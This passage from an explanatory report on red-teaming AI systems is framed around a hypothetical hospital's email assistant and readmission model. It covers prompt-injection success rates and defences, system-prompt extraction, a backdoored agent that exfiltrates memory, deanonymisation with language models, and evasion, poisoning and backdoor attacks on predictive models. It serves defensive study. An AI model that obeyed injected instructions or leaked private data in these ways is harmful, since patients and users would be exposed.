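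Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, found much lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the following results for an attacker with 15 attempts.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

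The test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

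Opus 5 seems to be an improvement on Opus 4.8, since both faced the same test. The comparison with other companies' models is less certain because Anthropic helped design the test and may have trained its models against similar attacks. Even a 2.0% rate, if it applied in practice, would mean that an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 clinicians' assistants would get about 20 of them to follow the instructions.

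Developers' own reports on prompt injection are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5 on connected services, and Google had published none for Gemini 3. OpenAI later released more results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few attacks worked directly through chat, but more worked through tools and outside content, which are the main routes for attacks on an email assistant.

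### Defences that make the model less likely to obey

Some defences still let an agent read private data and untrusted text and send data out, but try to stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues compared five such defences on 20 attacks and up to 10 tasks where agents were especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
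| Telling the model to ignore instructions in material it reads | 14.3% |
| Marking where fetched text begins and ends | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing fetched text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

Telling the model to ignore planted instructions worked best, but it also changed the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, which rose by 42.4 percentage points for one model and fell by 16.9 for another. The two classifiers were designed to detect harmful conversations, which may explain why they missed so many instructions hidden in files.

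The attacks in this comparison did not adapt to the defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections based only on whether earlier versions had worked. The PIGuard classifier blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The 14.3% in the table could therefore be too optimistic for a hospital facing a persistent attacker.

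Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked much more often when the user did not specify an action and left the agent to do whatever the material called for. For example, "Deal with this email" is riskier than "tell me what date this patient is asking for". OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access, according to Fortune (2025). Clinicians can follow this advice for single messages, but it removes much of the convenience of an assistant that handles the whole inbox.

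### Defences that remove one of the conditions

Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software disables the others. An agent that only has to summarise emails gets the reading tool but not the sending tool, so it cannot email data to an attacker. The filter reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

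In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This is true of the email assistant whenever the clinician asks it to send replies. The filter can also fail if the agent cannot plan in advance which tools it will need, or if it keeps the same context for several tasks, because an attacker can then inject an instruction to wait until a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs.

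Limiting the assistant to existing correspondents would not solve the problem either, since the stranger becomes a correspondent by writing to the clinician. The hospital could instead block any message to an outsider that contains material the assistant fetched from patient records. This rule works even if the model follows the injection, as long as ordinary software enforces it and tracks where the material came from. It would also block some legitimate replies, such as test results a patient has requested, so a clinician would have to send those.

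Another option is to divide the work between two models. The first model reads the stranger's email but has no access to records or the sending tool. It can pass on only values in a fixed format, such as "appointment request, 14 May". The second model has access to records but never receives the email. This keeps untrusted text away from private data, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection could still change the values. A stranger might put a wrong appointment date in the calendar, but could not use the date field to ask for a patient's test results.

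Ma and colleagues found that defences of this general kind, which restrict what the agent can do, were among those that still gave protection when attackers adapted. They seem the better choice for the hospital because they do not depend on recognising every wording of an attack.

### Leaks from document stores

An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation can also reveal documents to the wrong employee. A survey by Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, reviews 72 papers on privacy in these systems. Such systems usually divide documents into short passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input.

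Searching by similarity of meaning doesn't check whether the user is allowed to read a passage. Suppose the hospital puts clinical guidelines, patients' letters and staff files into one store. A receptionist asks when a certain doctor will be back, and the closest passage comes from the doctor's sick-leave record. The model may then include the diagnosis in its answer, even though nobody has attacked the system.

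The software should therefore check what the receptionist may read before it searches. Telling the model to keep staff records confidential is a weaker protection, because the diagnosis is already in its input and an unusual question may lead the model to reveal it. According to the survey, removing personal information from the store itself is also difficult, because some questions require that information to find the right passage. For example, an assistant cannot find Mrs Khan's letter by her name if the hospital has deleted every name. For such questions, the system can remove the information only after the search.

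Someone with permission to ask questions can also use membership inference to find out whether a document is in the store, for example by asking about a detail that appears nowhere else. The store may simply return the detail, whereas a similar attack on the readmission model's training data requires the attacker to detect a small change in a score. The hospital can delete a document from the store at once, but removing a patient's influence from a trained model generally requires retraining it.

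The embeddings themselves need protection, but a hospital might store them less carefully than the letters because they look like meaningless numbers. An attacker who obtains an embedding and can use the same embedding model can guess the text, compare the guess's embedding with the stolen one, and keep revising the guess to bring the two closer. John Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, rebuilt short passages this way and recovered full names from clinical notes. Some predictive systems have the same weakness. Face recognisers often store an embedding of each person's face, from which an attacker may be able to reconstruct a likeness.

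### Leaks from system prompts and memory

The assistant's system prompt is part of its input in every conversation, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it. This does little harm to privacy if the prompt contains only rules about tone and opening hours, but the leak is serious if an administrator has added a database password or a list of well-known patients who need special handling. The hospital should keep such information where the model cannot read it, because an instruction to keep the prompt secret is open to the same kinds of attack as any other instruction.

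Bodea and colleagues instead use "prompt extraction" to mean recovering what other users typed. This kind is usually worse for patients, because clinicians' requests contain names and symptoms. It can happen if the hospital stores old conversations where the system can retrieve them when other employees ask questions.

Long-term memory creates a similar risk. Some assistants save notes from one conversation for later ones, so a note about one patient may appear in a reply about another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment with synthetic data in which agents with a planted backdoor sent the contents of their memory to an outside server when certain topics came up. The readmission model does not have this weakness because it keeps nothing between queries.

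### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper may learn the topic of a conversation with an AI assistant without reading any of it. Many assistants send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but an internet provider or anyone else who can observe the connection can usually still see the size and timing of each piece. Answers about different subjects tend to contain different patterns of long and short words.

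In *Whisper Leak* (2025), researchers at Microsoft trained classifiers to recognise conversations about a chosen sensitive topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. In such an attack, the eavesdropper uses predictive AI to obtain private information from generative AI.

As with membership inference, the value of a match depends on the base rate. Suppose an observer monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 10 are about abortion, with a classifier that detects half of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 5 conversations correctly and about 10 wrongly. A flag would be poor evidence about any one person, but the observer could still use the flags to choose whom to investigate.

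Developers can add random padding to each piece, which increases the amount of data sent, or send several pieces together, which slows the display. An eavesdropper can learn much less from the readmission model because its whole answer is one short number.

### True information for the wrong person

An assistant can also breach privacy without any attack or technical fault, by sending accurate information to someone who should not have it. Whether it should share a diagnosis, for example, depends on who is asking and why. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from.

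The theory describes each flow by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it passes. It is appropriate for a clinician to send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist for treatment, but not to the patient's employer, even if the other four features are the same. A filter that looks only for diagnoses would treat the two messages alike.

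In 2023, Niloofar Mireshghallah and others used this theory to build the ConfAIde benchmark. In some of its questions, a model judges whether a flow of information is acceptable. In others, it reads about one person confiding in another and has to write something for a third. Liao and colleagues cite the main result, that GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% in contexts where humans would not.

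The figures show that a capable model can fail at this without an attacker, but not how often a current assistant would, because those models are now several generations old. The benchmark also relies on people's general expectations, whereas a hospital has more specific rules. Most people might expect a daughter to hear about her elderly father's test results, but the hospital may need his consent first.

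Testers could adapt the method to the hospital by writing one request and changing a single feature at a time. They might ask for the same test result on behalf of the patient, a specialist, the patient's daughter and the patient's employer. They should also count how often the assistant withholds information from someone who needs it. An assistant that never shares anything would pass a test for leaks, but a specialist who did not learn about a patient's allergy could seriously harm the patient.

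A readmission score can also reach the wrong person, for instance if the hospital sends it to an insurer. The hospital can control this with ordinary access rules because the model does not determine who receives the score. The email assistant, however, generates the content of each message, and someone entitled to a reply may not be entitled to every detail in it.

### Inferring personal attributes from ordinary text

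Language models can also work out facts that a text never states. For example, a complaint about a certain kind of road junction, a mention of a school holiday and a local word for a sandwich are all clues to where someone lives. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer attributes such as location, age, occupation and income from Reddit users' comments. The models were often right. Software that removes explicit personal details gave limited protection, because many of the clues were in ordinary remarks.

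Staab and colleagues checked the models' answers against labels from people who had read the comments, so the experiment mostly tested attributes that a careful human reader could also infer. It is weaker evidence about facts that no reader could find. The main danger is scale, because a program can go through thousands of users' comments cheaply, while a person might need a long time to study one user's.

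Predictive AI can also infer attributes from text, and researchers trained classifiers to estimate an author's age or sex long before modern language models. Someone with no technical training can ask a language model about any attribute, without the labeled examples that a classifier needs for each one.

This also differs from attribute inference against a predictive model such as the one for warfarin doses. In that attack, the model was a source of information about the patient. Here the attacker uses the model to infer information from the person's own writing. The victim may never have used the system or appeared in its training data, and private training would not protect them.

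### From attributes to a name

A few attributes can be enough to identify someone. For example, a language model might infer that an anonymous writer in a city of 200,000 people is a woman (half the population), in her thirties (one in eight), a nurse (one in 50) and the mother of twins (one in 50). If these attributes are independent, only about five people fit all four. But if each inference has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only about 66%, and a single error can exclude the real writer.

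Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of search in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their method uses language models to extract identifying details from a person's posts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. One experiment matched accounts on the discussion site Hacker News with profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. The researchers chose people who had linked the two themselves, so that the correct matches were known, and then removed the direct identifiers. People who openly link their accounts may be easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, so the results could overstate the risk to people who hide their identity.

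The same methods could defeat a hospital's attempt to anonymise letters before sharing them with researchers. A letter without a name or address might still mention a rare operation, a job at the local brewery and a daughter's wedding in June. A red team could test the letters by giving a language model the public information an outsider would have and counting how many patients it identifies correctly. The team should also count wrong identifications, since a person the model wrongly links to a psychiatric letter may suffer much the same harm as the real patient.

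## Experiments that make predictive models decide wrongly

A predictive model can harm someone without revealing anything about them if a person or program acts on its wrong answer. If the readmission model scores a sick patient too low, no nurse calls, and a complication may go unnoticed. If it scores a healthy patient too high, a nurse wastes ten minutes on a call. The harm depends on both how often the score is wrong and what the hospital does with it.

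An attacker can cause wrong answers by changing a trained model's inputs (evasion) or by interfering with its training (poisoning). Models also give wrong answers without an attack, often more for some groups of people than for others.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In evasion, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x that makes the model f give an answer t of the attacker's choice:

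minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. In another common version, the attacker fixes the largest change allowed and searches within that limit for the input the model gets most wrong.

Tiny changes to an input can make a model decide wrongly because their effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a photograph of 10,000 pixels shows a stop sign. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph has a score of 1, or a probability of 73%. An attacker changes the brightness of every pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by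 2. The new score is −1, and the probability is 27%. A person would hardly notice the difference, since 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

The readmission model has fewer inputs for an attacker to change. If it has 20 inputs, also scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, the attacker has to change every input by a fifth of its range to lower the score by 2. If the attacker can change only four inputs, each has to change by its entire range.

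### From full access to none

An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each input would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method changes every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the error. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the calculation above. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change back within the permitted limit if it has gone over.

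With black-box access, the attacker can estimate the gradient by altering the input slightly and watching how the probabilities change. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A transferred attack may need no queries to the target model beforehand. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds an input that fools it and submits that input to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

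The research organisation RAND measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then used the fast gradient sign method on images outside its training set.

| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
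|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so even the least informed attacker made the network nearly useless. Secrecy may protect other models better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any substitute trained on similar pictures closely resembles the target because CIFAR-10 images are so alike.

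### Stickers on road signs

An attacker would have to break into a car to alter the pixels inside its camera system. Physical attacks instead add a pattern to the road sign, so the pattern has to work from different distances and angles and in different light.

In a well-known early success, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give the attackers' chosen answer in all laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon challenged this result. A classifier only has to label a picture, whereas a detector also has to find the sign in a street scene. The best detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).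 Researchers then designed attacks for detectors, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, in real driving conditions.

A much broader test suggests that such successes transfer poorly between cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks, meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, on four recent cars from brands that sell well in the United States. They designed the stickers on substitute models, then drove towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and 28 never worked, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported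 an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred between models.

Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. But chance cannot explain why the attacks failed in all 84 runs across the 28 combinations.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is partly responsible. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. With an independent 90% chance at each of ten such moments, it succeeds overall only 35% of the time. Making the car see a sign that isn't there is easier, because one success is enough. A 10% chance at each of ten moments gives a 65% chance overall. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some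 hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less.

However, memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted every attack and both successful attacks were on a car that had it.

### Glasses and stickers on faces

A face recogniser converts a photograph into an embedding and reports a match if its similarity to a stored embedding is above a threshold. In a dodging attack, a person wears a disguise to try to bring the similarity below the threshold. In an impersonation attack, the wearer tries to match a particular other person. Impersonation is usually harder because few of the changes that make a face less like its owner's also make it more like the target's.

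Mahmood Sharif and others demonstrated both in 2016 with printed eyeglass frames. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), some of the models the frames fooled were trained on only ten people, five from the researchers' laboratory and five celebrities. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested a later version of the frames on recognisers trained on much larger collections of faces. The frames worked when the researchers added them digitally but failed when people wore them. The paper's own attack, which used stickers on the face, did better, but its success at impersonation fell by 50% on average between the digital and physical tests.

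Dodging can work well for a particular wearer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), a sticker lowered the similarity score between one person's face and their stored photograph from 0.91 to 0.27. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an attack that projected light onto the faces of 50 people and fooled two open-source systems and one commercial one. Such attacks have improved, but *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that they often still require special equipment, fabrication or a pattern made for one identity. Criminals trying to get past a face check have generally used simpler disguises.

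### RAND's test of military use

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an enemy could hide a vehicle from AI that analyses surveillance footage. They attached printed patches to a Jeep, drove it through a desert property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of the three detection models.

When the researchers added the patches digitally, the detection rate fell to nearly zero. The printed patches interfered with detection only up to an altitude of about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Against aircraft at realistic distances, an enemy might need a patch the size of a football field. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the system would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, often enough to track it. That calculation favours the detection system because it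 treats the frames as independent, whereas a patch that works from one angle will probably work for many frames in a row.

Simpler methods sometimes worked better than optimised ones. A speaker-identification system recognised 82% of voice clips on average. An optimised attack reduced this to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the optimised attack was designed to fool transcription software.

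Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The evidence supports this for patches seen from the air, but they did not study decoys. If a military system retains detections as the cars do, making it detect a false target could be easier than hiding a real one.

### Poisoning

An attacker may need little control over a predictive model to make it decide wrongly. Blaine Nelson and others demonstrated this in 2008 with a poisoning attack on a spam filter that learns how often each word appears in spam. The attacker sends junk messages full of words that are common in legitimate email. The filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. It then blocks so much legitimate email that people stop using it.

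How much of the training data an attacker must control depends on the goal. Vassilev and colleagues note that ruining a whole model by falsifying labels may require a large percentage of the training records. Corrupting its answers for one subgroup requires a number of records proportional to that subgroup's size.

Suppose the readmission model's training data covers 5,000 patients. Twenty of them have a certain combination of illnesses, and the hospital readmitted 16 of those 20. An attacker inserts 20 false records of similar patients who were not readmitted. The subgroup's readmission rate in the data falls from 80% to 40%, although the false records make up only 0.4% of the data. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, so a routine performance test would probably miss the attack.

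Differential privacy limits the effect of a single false record. But with δ = 0, 20 false records can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^(20ε), so the guarantee is almost meaningless even at ε = 1. Controlling who can add or edit records is a more practical protection for a hospital.

### Backdoors

In 2017, Tianyu Gu and others introduced BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack on image classifiers. They added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier worked normally on ordinary pictures but gave the chosen label when the patch appeared. In one experiment, a sticker on a stop sign made the classifier label it a speed limit sign. Emily Wenger and others later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in backdoor attacks on face recognition models.

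A backdoor can need fewer records than an attack on a natural subgroup, because the attacker can choose a trigger that no genuine record contains. If 25 false records in the readmission data share an unusual pair of billing codes and are all labeled "not readmitted", no genuine record with those codes has a different outcome. They would be 0.5% of 5,000 records, and whether a model learned the pattern from so few would depend on its design. A larger share of false records makes the backdoor more reliable but also easier to find. Clean-label backdoors, where the attacker cannot change the outcomes, generally need more records.

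Testers can look for a backdoor by searching for a small pattern that makes the model give the same answer for many different inputs. They can also train a second model to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones, but this may require thousands of example models. Most such methods assume a fixed pattern in an image. Vassilev and colleagues explain that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. For example, an unusual pair of billing codes that looks like a backdoor might really indicate a healthy patient.

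### Unequal error rates

Even without an attacker, a model can fail one group of patients while its overall results look good. Suppose the readmission model misses 40% of readmissions in a district that accounts for 5% of a city's total, and 20% in the rest of the city. The overall miss rate is 21%, so a test that reports only that figure would hide the problem.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made such differences widely known. They tested three companies' programs for labelling a face as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. They sorted the photographs by sex and skin tone and found that all three programs made the most errors on darker-skinned women. A year later, a follow-up by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had reduced these errors.

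NIST tests face recognition, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. In 2019 it published error rates by sex, age and region of birth for many commercial algorithms. The rate of false matches, in which the algorithm treats two people as one, varied much more between groups than the rate of missed matches. Many algorithms had higher false match rates for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, and for women than for men. Some algorithms from China did not have the higher rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the developer's choice of training data matters.

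NIST continues to test new algorithms and publish results by group. Accuracy has improved greatly, but false match rates still differ between groups, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. These differences matter most when police search a large collection of photographs. Suppose the same threshold gives a false match in 1 of 10,000 comparisons for one group and 1 of 1,000 for another. A search of 10,000 photographs from each group would then return, on average, one wrong person from the first group and ten from the second.

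### The Twitter bounty and the definition of red teaming

In 2021 Twitter published the code for a model it had used to crop pictures and offered prizes at DEF CON, a hacker convention, to outsiders who found harms in it. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, and the crop kept that part. Users had already complained that it favoured white faces, and Twitter's own tests had found some differences by race and sex.

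The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, used a generative model to gradually alter artificial faces until the cropping model rated them as more noticeable. The changes tended to make the faces younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants looked at whether the crop cut out people with white hair, or was more likely to keep text in the Latin alphabet than in Arabic script.

Such audits count as red teaming under Vassilev and colleagues' broad definition, but their catalogue of attacks does not include them. *Gender Shades* resembles a benchmark because it ran the same photographs through every program. Kulynych's entry is more like a red team's work, since he searched for inputs that changed the model's answer, much as an attacker does in an evasion attack.

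A test on a representative sample can estimate how often a model fails each group, but only for the groups its designers thought to include. Although a search can find a bias nobody expected, it does not show how many people the bias affects. A hospital could use a search to find suspicious patterns in the readmission model and then measure them on real patients.

### Defences against evasion and their costs

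Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its usual form, it looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average over training examples (x, y) of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

where r is the largest change the developer wants the model to withstand. The developer has to attack every example repeatedly as the model changes. With 40 attack steps per example, training takes roughly 41 times as much gradient computation. Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

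Adversarial training may not protect against a different kind of attack. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested defences against the eyeglass attack on a face recogniser for ten people. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20%, and accuracy under strong attacks was still below 40%.

Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the copies, the certified size is at least

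σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, the answer is safe against changes of size up to 0.58. But the change to the 10,000-pixel photograph earlier has size 2, even though it is almost invisible, so the proof doesn't cover it. Eyeglass frames change fewer pixels by much more. Against them, randomised smoothing left accuracy below 20% even for fairly weak attacks.

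More noise would extend the guarantee but make the classifier less accurate. Formal verification, which analyses the network mathematically, can also prove robustness, but it becomes too slow for large networks.

Many other defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one project in which researchers defeated 13 published defences, and in 2025 they still described it as an open problem to resist evasion without losing accuracy. They also report a trade-off between robustness and fairness, so a hospital that makes its model harder to attack should check again whether some patients now get worse predictions.

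### Pixels and application forms

Results on images are a poor guide to loan or hospital records, because an attacker can change only some entries and the altered record must still make sense. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that use such tabular data, says researchers had not thoroughly investigated evasion on it.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested attacks on models that predict whether a borrower will repay. They used nearly 400,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club. The attacker could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. The attacks reduced a logistic regression's chance of ranking a random good loan above a random bad one from 90.4% to 86.2%. The model also predicted about 1,300 fewer defaults among some 62,600 loans.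 In a preliminary test where attacks of the same strength could change every input, the chance of ranking the loans correctly fell to as low as 74%.

Even the restricted attack may be unrealistic. It could change each numerical input by up to a tenth of its range, and incomes in the raw data reached $8.7 million. Unless the researchers filtered out most of the very high incomes, an applicant could have overstated their income by hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a lender might well check.

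After adversarial training, the neural network ranked attacked applications correctly more than 95% of the time, whereas the original network ranked unaltered ones correctly 90.3% of the time. An attack should not make borrowers easier to assess, so the network had probably learned to recognise traces of the attack. Training against gradient-based attacks protected much less against random corruption of the entries. Niewzwaag and colleagues got the most balanced results by training on a mixture of attacks.

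Medical records have further constraints. A clinic can't change a patient's body mass index without changing their height or weight, and the hospital can check the number of earlier admissions against its own records. But a clinic could leave out a secondary diagnosis, and every remaining entry would be true. Similarly, a borrower could move a card balance to a relative's account for a week before applying for a loan. The application would be accurate that day, but the borrower would be no more likely to repay. To test the readmission model, a red team could list the fields a clinic controls, remove those the hospital can verify, and search for combinations of changes to the rest that lower the score and that a billing clerk would accept.

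## Experiments that elicit harmful output from generative models

Unlike a readmission score, a generative model's text can do harm as soon as someone reads it, for example if the email assistant insults a patient or encourages a patient's suicidal thoughts. The text can also help a user harm others, or contain false claims about someone who never used the system.

### Who decides what is harmful

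*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines 35 kinds of harm for a dataset that tests generative models in Korean. The harms range from hate speech, weapons, self-harm and fraud to defamation, political persuasion and the user's loss of autonomy. Specialists in AI, education and psychology selected them from two existing lists, choosing harms that matter internationally and in Korea and for which they could readily write test material. The list could therefore omit a serious harm because it is hard to test.

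Some of the definitions are hard to apply. Defamation means lowering someone's reputation by making specific false claims, so the tester has to know the facts. Political persuasion covers any content that instils a political message to influence people's opinions, which seems to include an ordinary campaign leaflet. A tester can't tell from a single answer that a user has lost their autonomy, since that would happen over months.

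Researchers often leave the definition of harm to somebody else. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the program that judged the answers. When a paper in the last two groups reports that an attack worked, whoever wrote an older dataset or trained a classifier may have decided what counted as harm.

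### A human red team of 324 people

Anthropic did much to establish experiments in which people write the attacks. Its *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through the online job platform Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each attacker held a short conversation with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers let the attackers decide what counted as harmful.

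The attackers didn't know which of four types of model they were talking to. One had no safety measures, and another had a prompt that showed it how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves. For the third, a program generated 16 answers and kept the two that it scored as least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth on people's preferences between answers. By the program's scores, the prompt made little difference, and the fourth type became harder to attack as model size increased. The third type was hardest to attack at most sizes, but often because its answers were evasive.

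Attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the conversations by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Attempts to elicit non-violent unethical behaviour worked relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. According to a summary from Anthropic, attackers rated misinformation attempts as more successful than attempts involving digital piracy. In another 916 attacks, attackers sought personal information. The models apparently invented some of the addresses they supplied, while other details, such as social security numbers, were difficult to check.

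The dataset reflects the people who made it. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks, and a few reused one template with different words because Mechanical Turk paid by the task. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the models had been trained on code. An attacker without a chemistry degree couldn't tell whether a dangerous-looking recipe would work.

Three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 conversations again, and they often disagreed with the attacker and with one another. Ganguli and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa:

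κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means raters agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. If 35% of attacks count as successes, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 54.5% of the time, so a kappa of 0.49 means two raters agree on about 77% of the conversations.

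### Automated red teaming

People are slow and expensive, and reading abuse all day can distress them. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) had already shown how a language model can write the attacks instead. In its current form, the method is usually a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt, often by rewriting an earlier one.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge, which may be a classifier or another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful.
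4. The program keeps the prompts that worked best, and the attacker model starts from those in the next round.

The 2022 work found that a chatbot discussed some groups of people offensively and repeated private training data. The chatbot also gave out personal and hospital phone numbers as its own contact details, a failure that few human attackers would have thought to look for.

The attacker model's main weakness is that it may produce many versions of one idea. Some programs counter this by requiring it to cover a grid of risk categories and styles, but the grid contains only what its designers thought of. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) instead had the attacker model write as a particular person, such as a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. This produced more successful attacks than a leading grid-based method,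 and the attacks were no less varied, although the gain depended on the persona. Deng and colleagues accept that an invented persona only approximates a real person's perspective. When 11 practitioners wrote personas themselves, they were more reluctant to escalate the harm if they wrote in the first person, which would not be a problem in automated attacks.

These experiments can also test the wrong target, because a bare model may behave differently from the product built on it. Tests of prompt injection can have the same problem.

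The judge's mistakes are harder to notice because they are included in the success rate, and the attacker model learns from them. If the judge wrongly treats fiction as dangerous, the loop will produce more and more fiction. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the attacks and judge the answers, and it was also one of their six targets, so any blind spot in GPT-4o could affect the whole loop.

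### Eight judges and the same answers

Wan and colleagues measured how much results depend on which judge scores the models' answers. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two published attacks, and had eight automated judges score the same answers. For the first attack, one researcher also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand.

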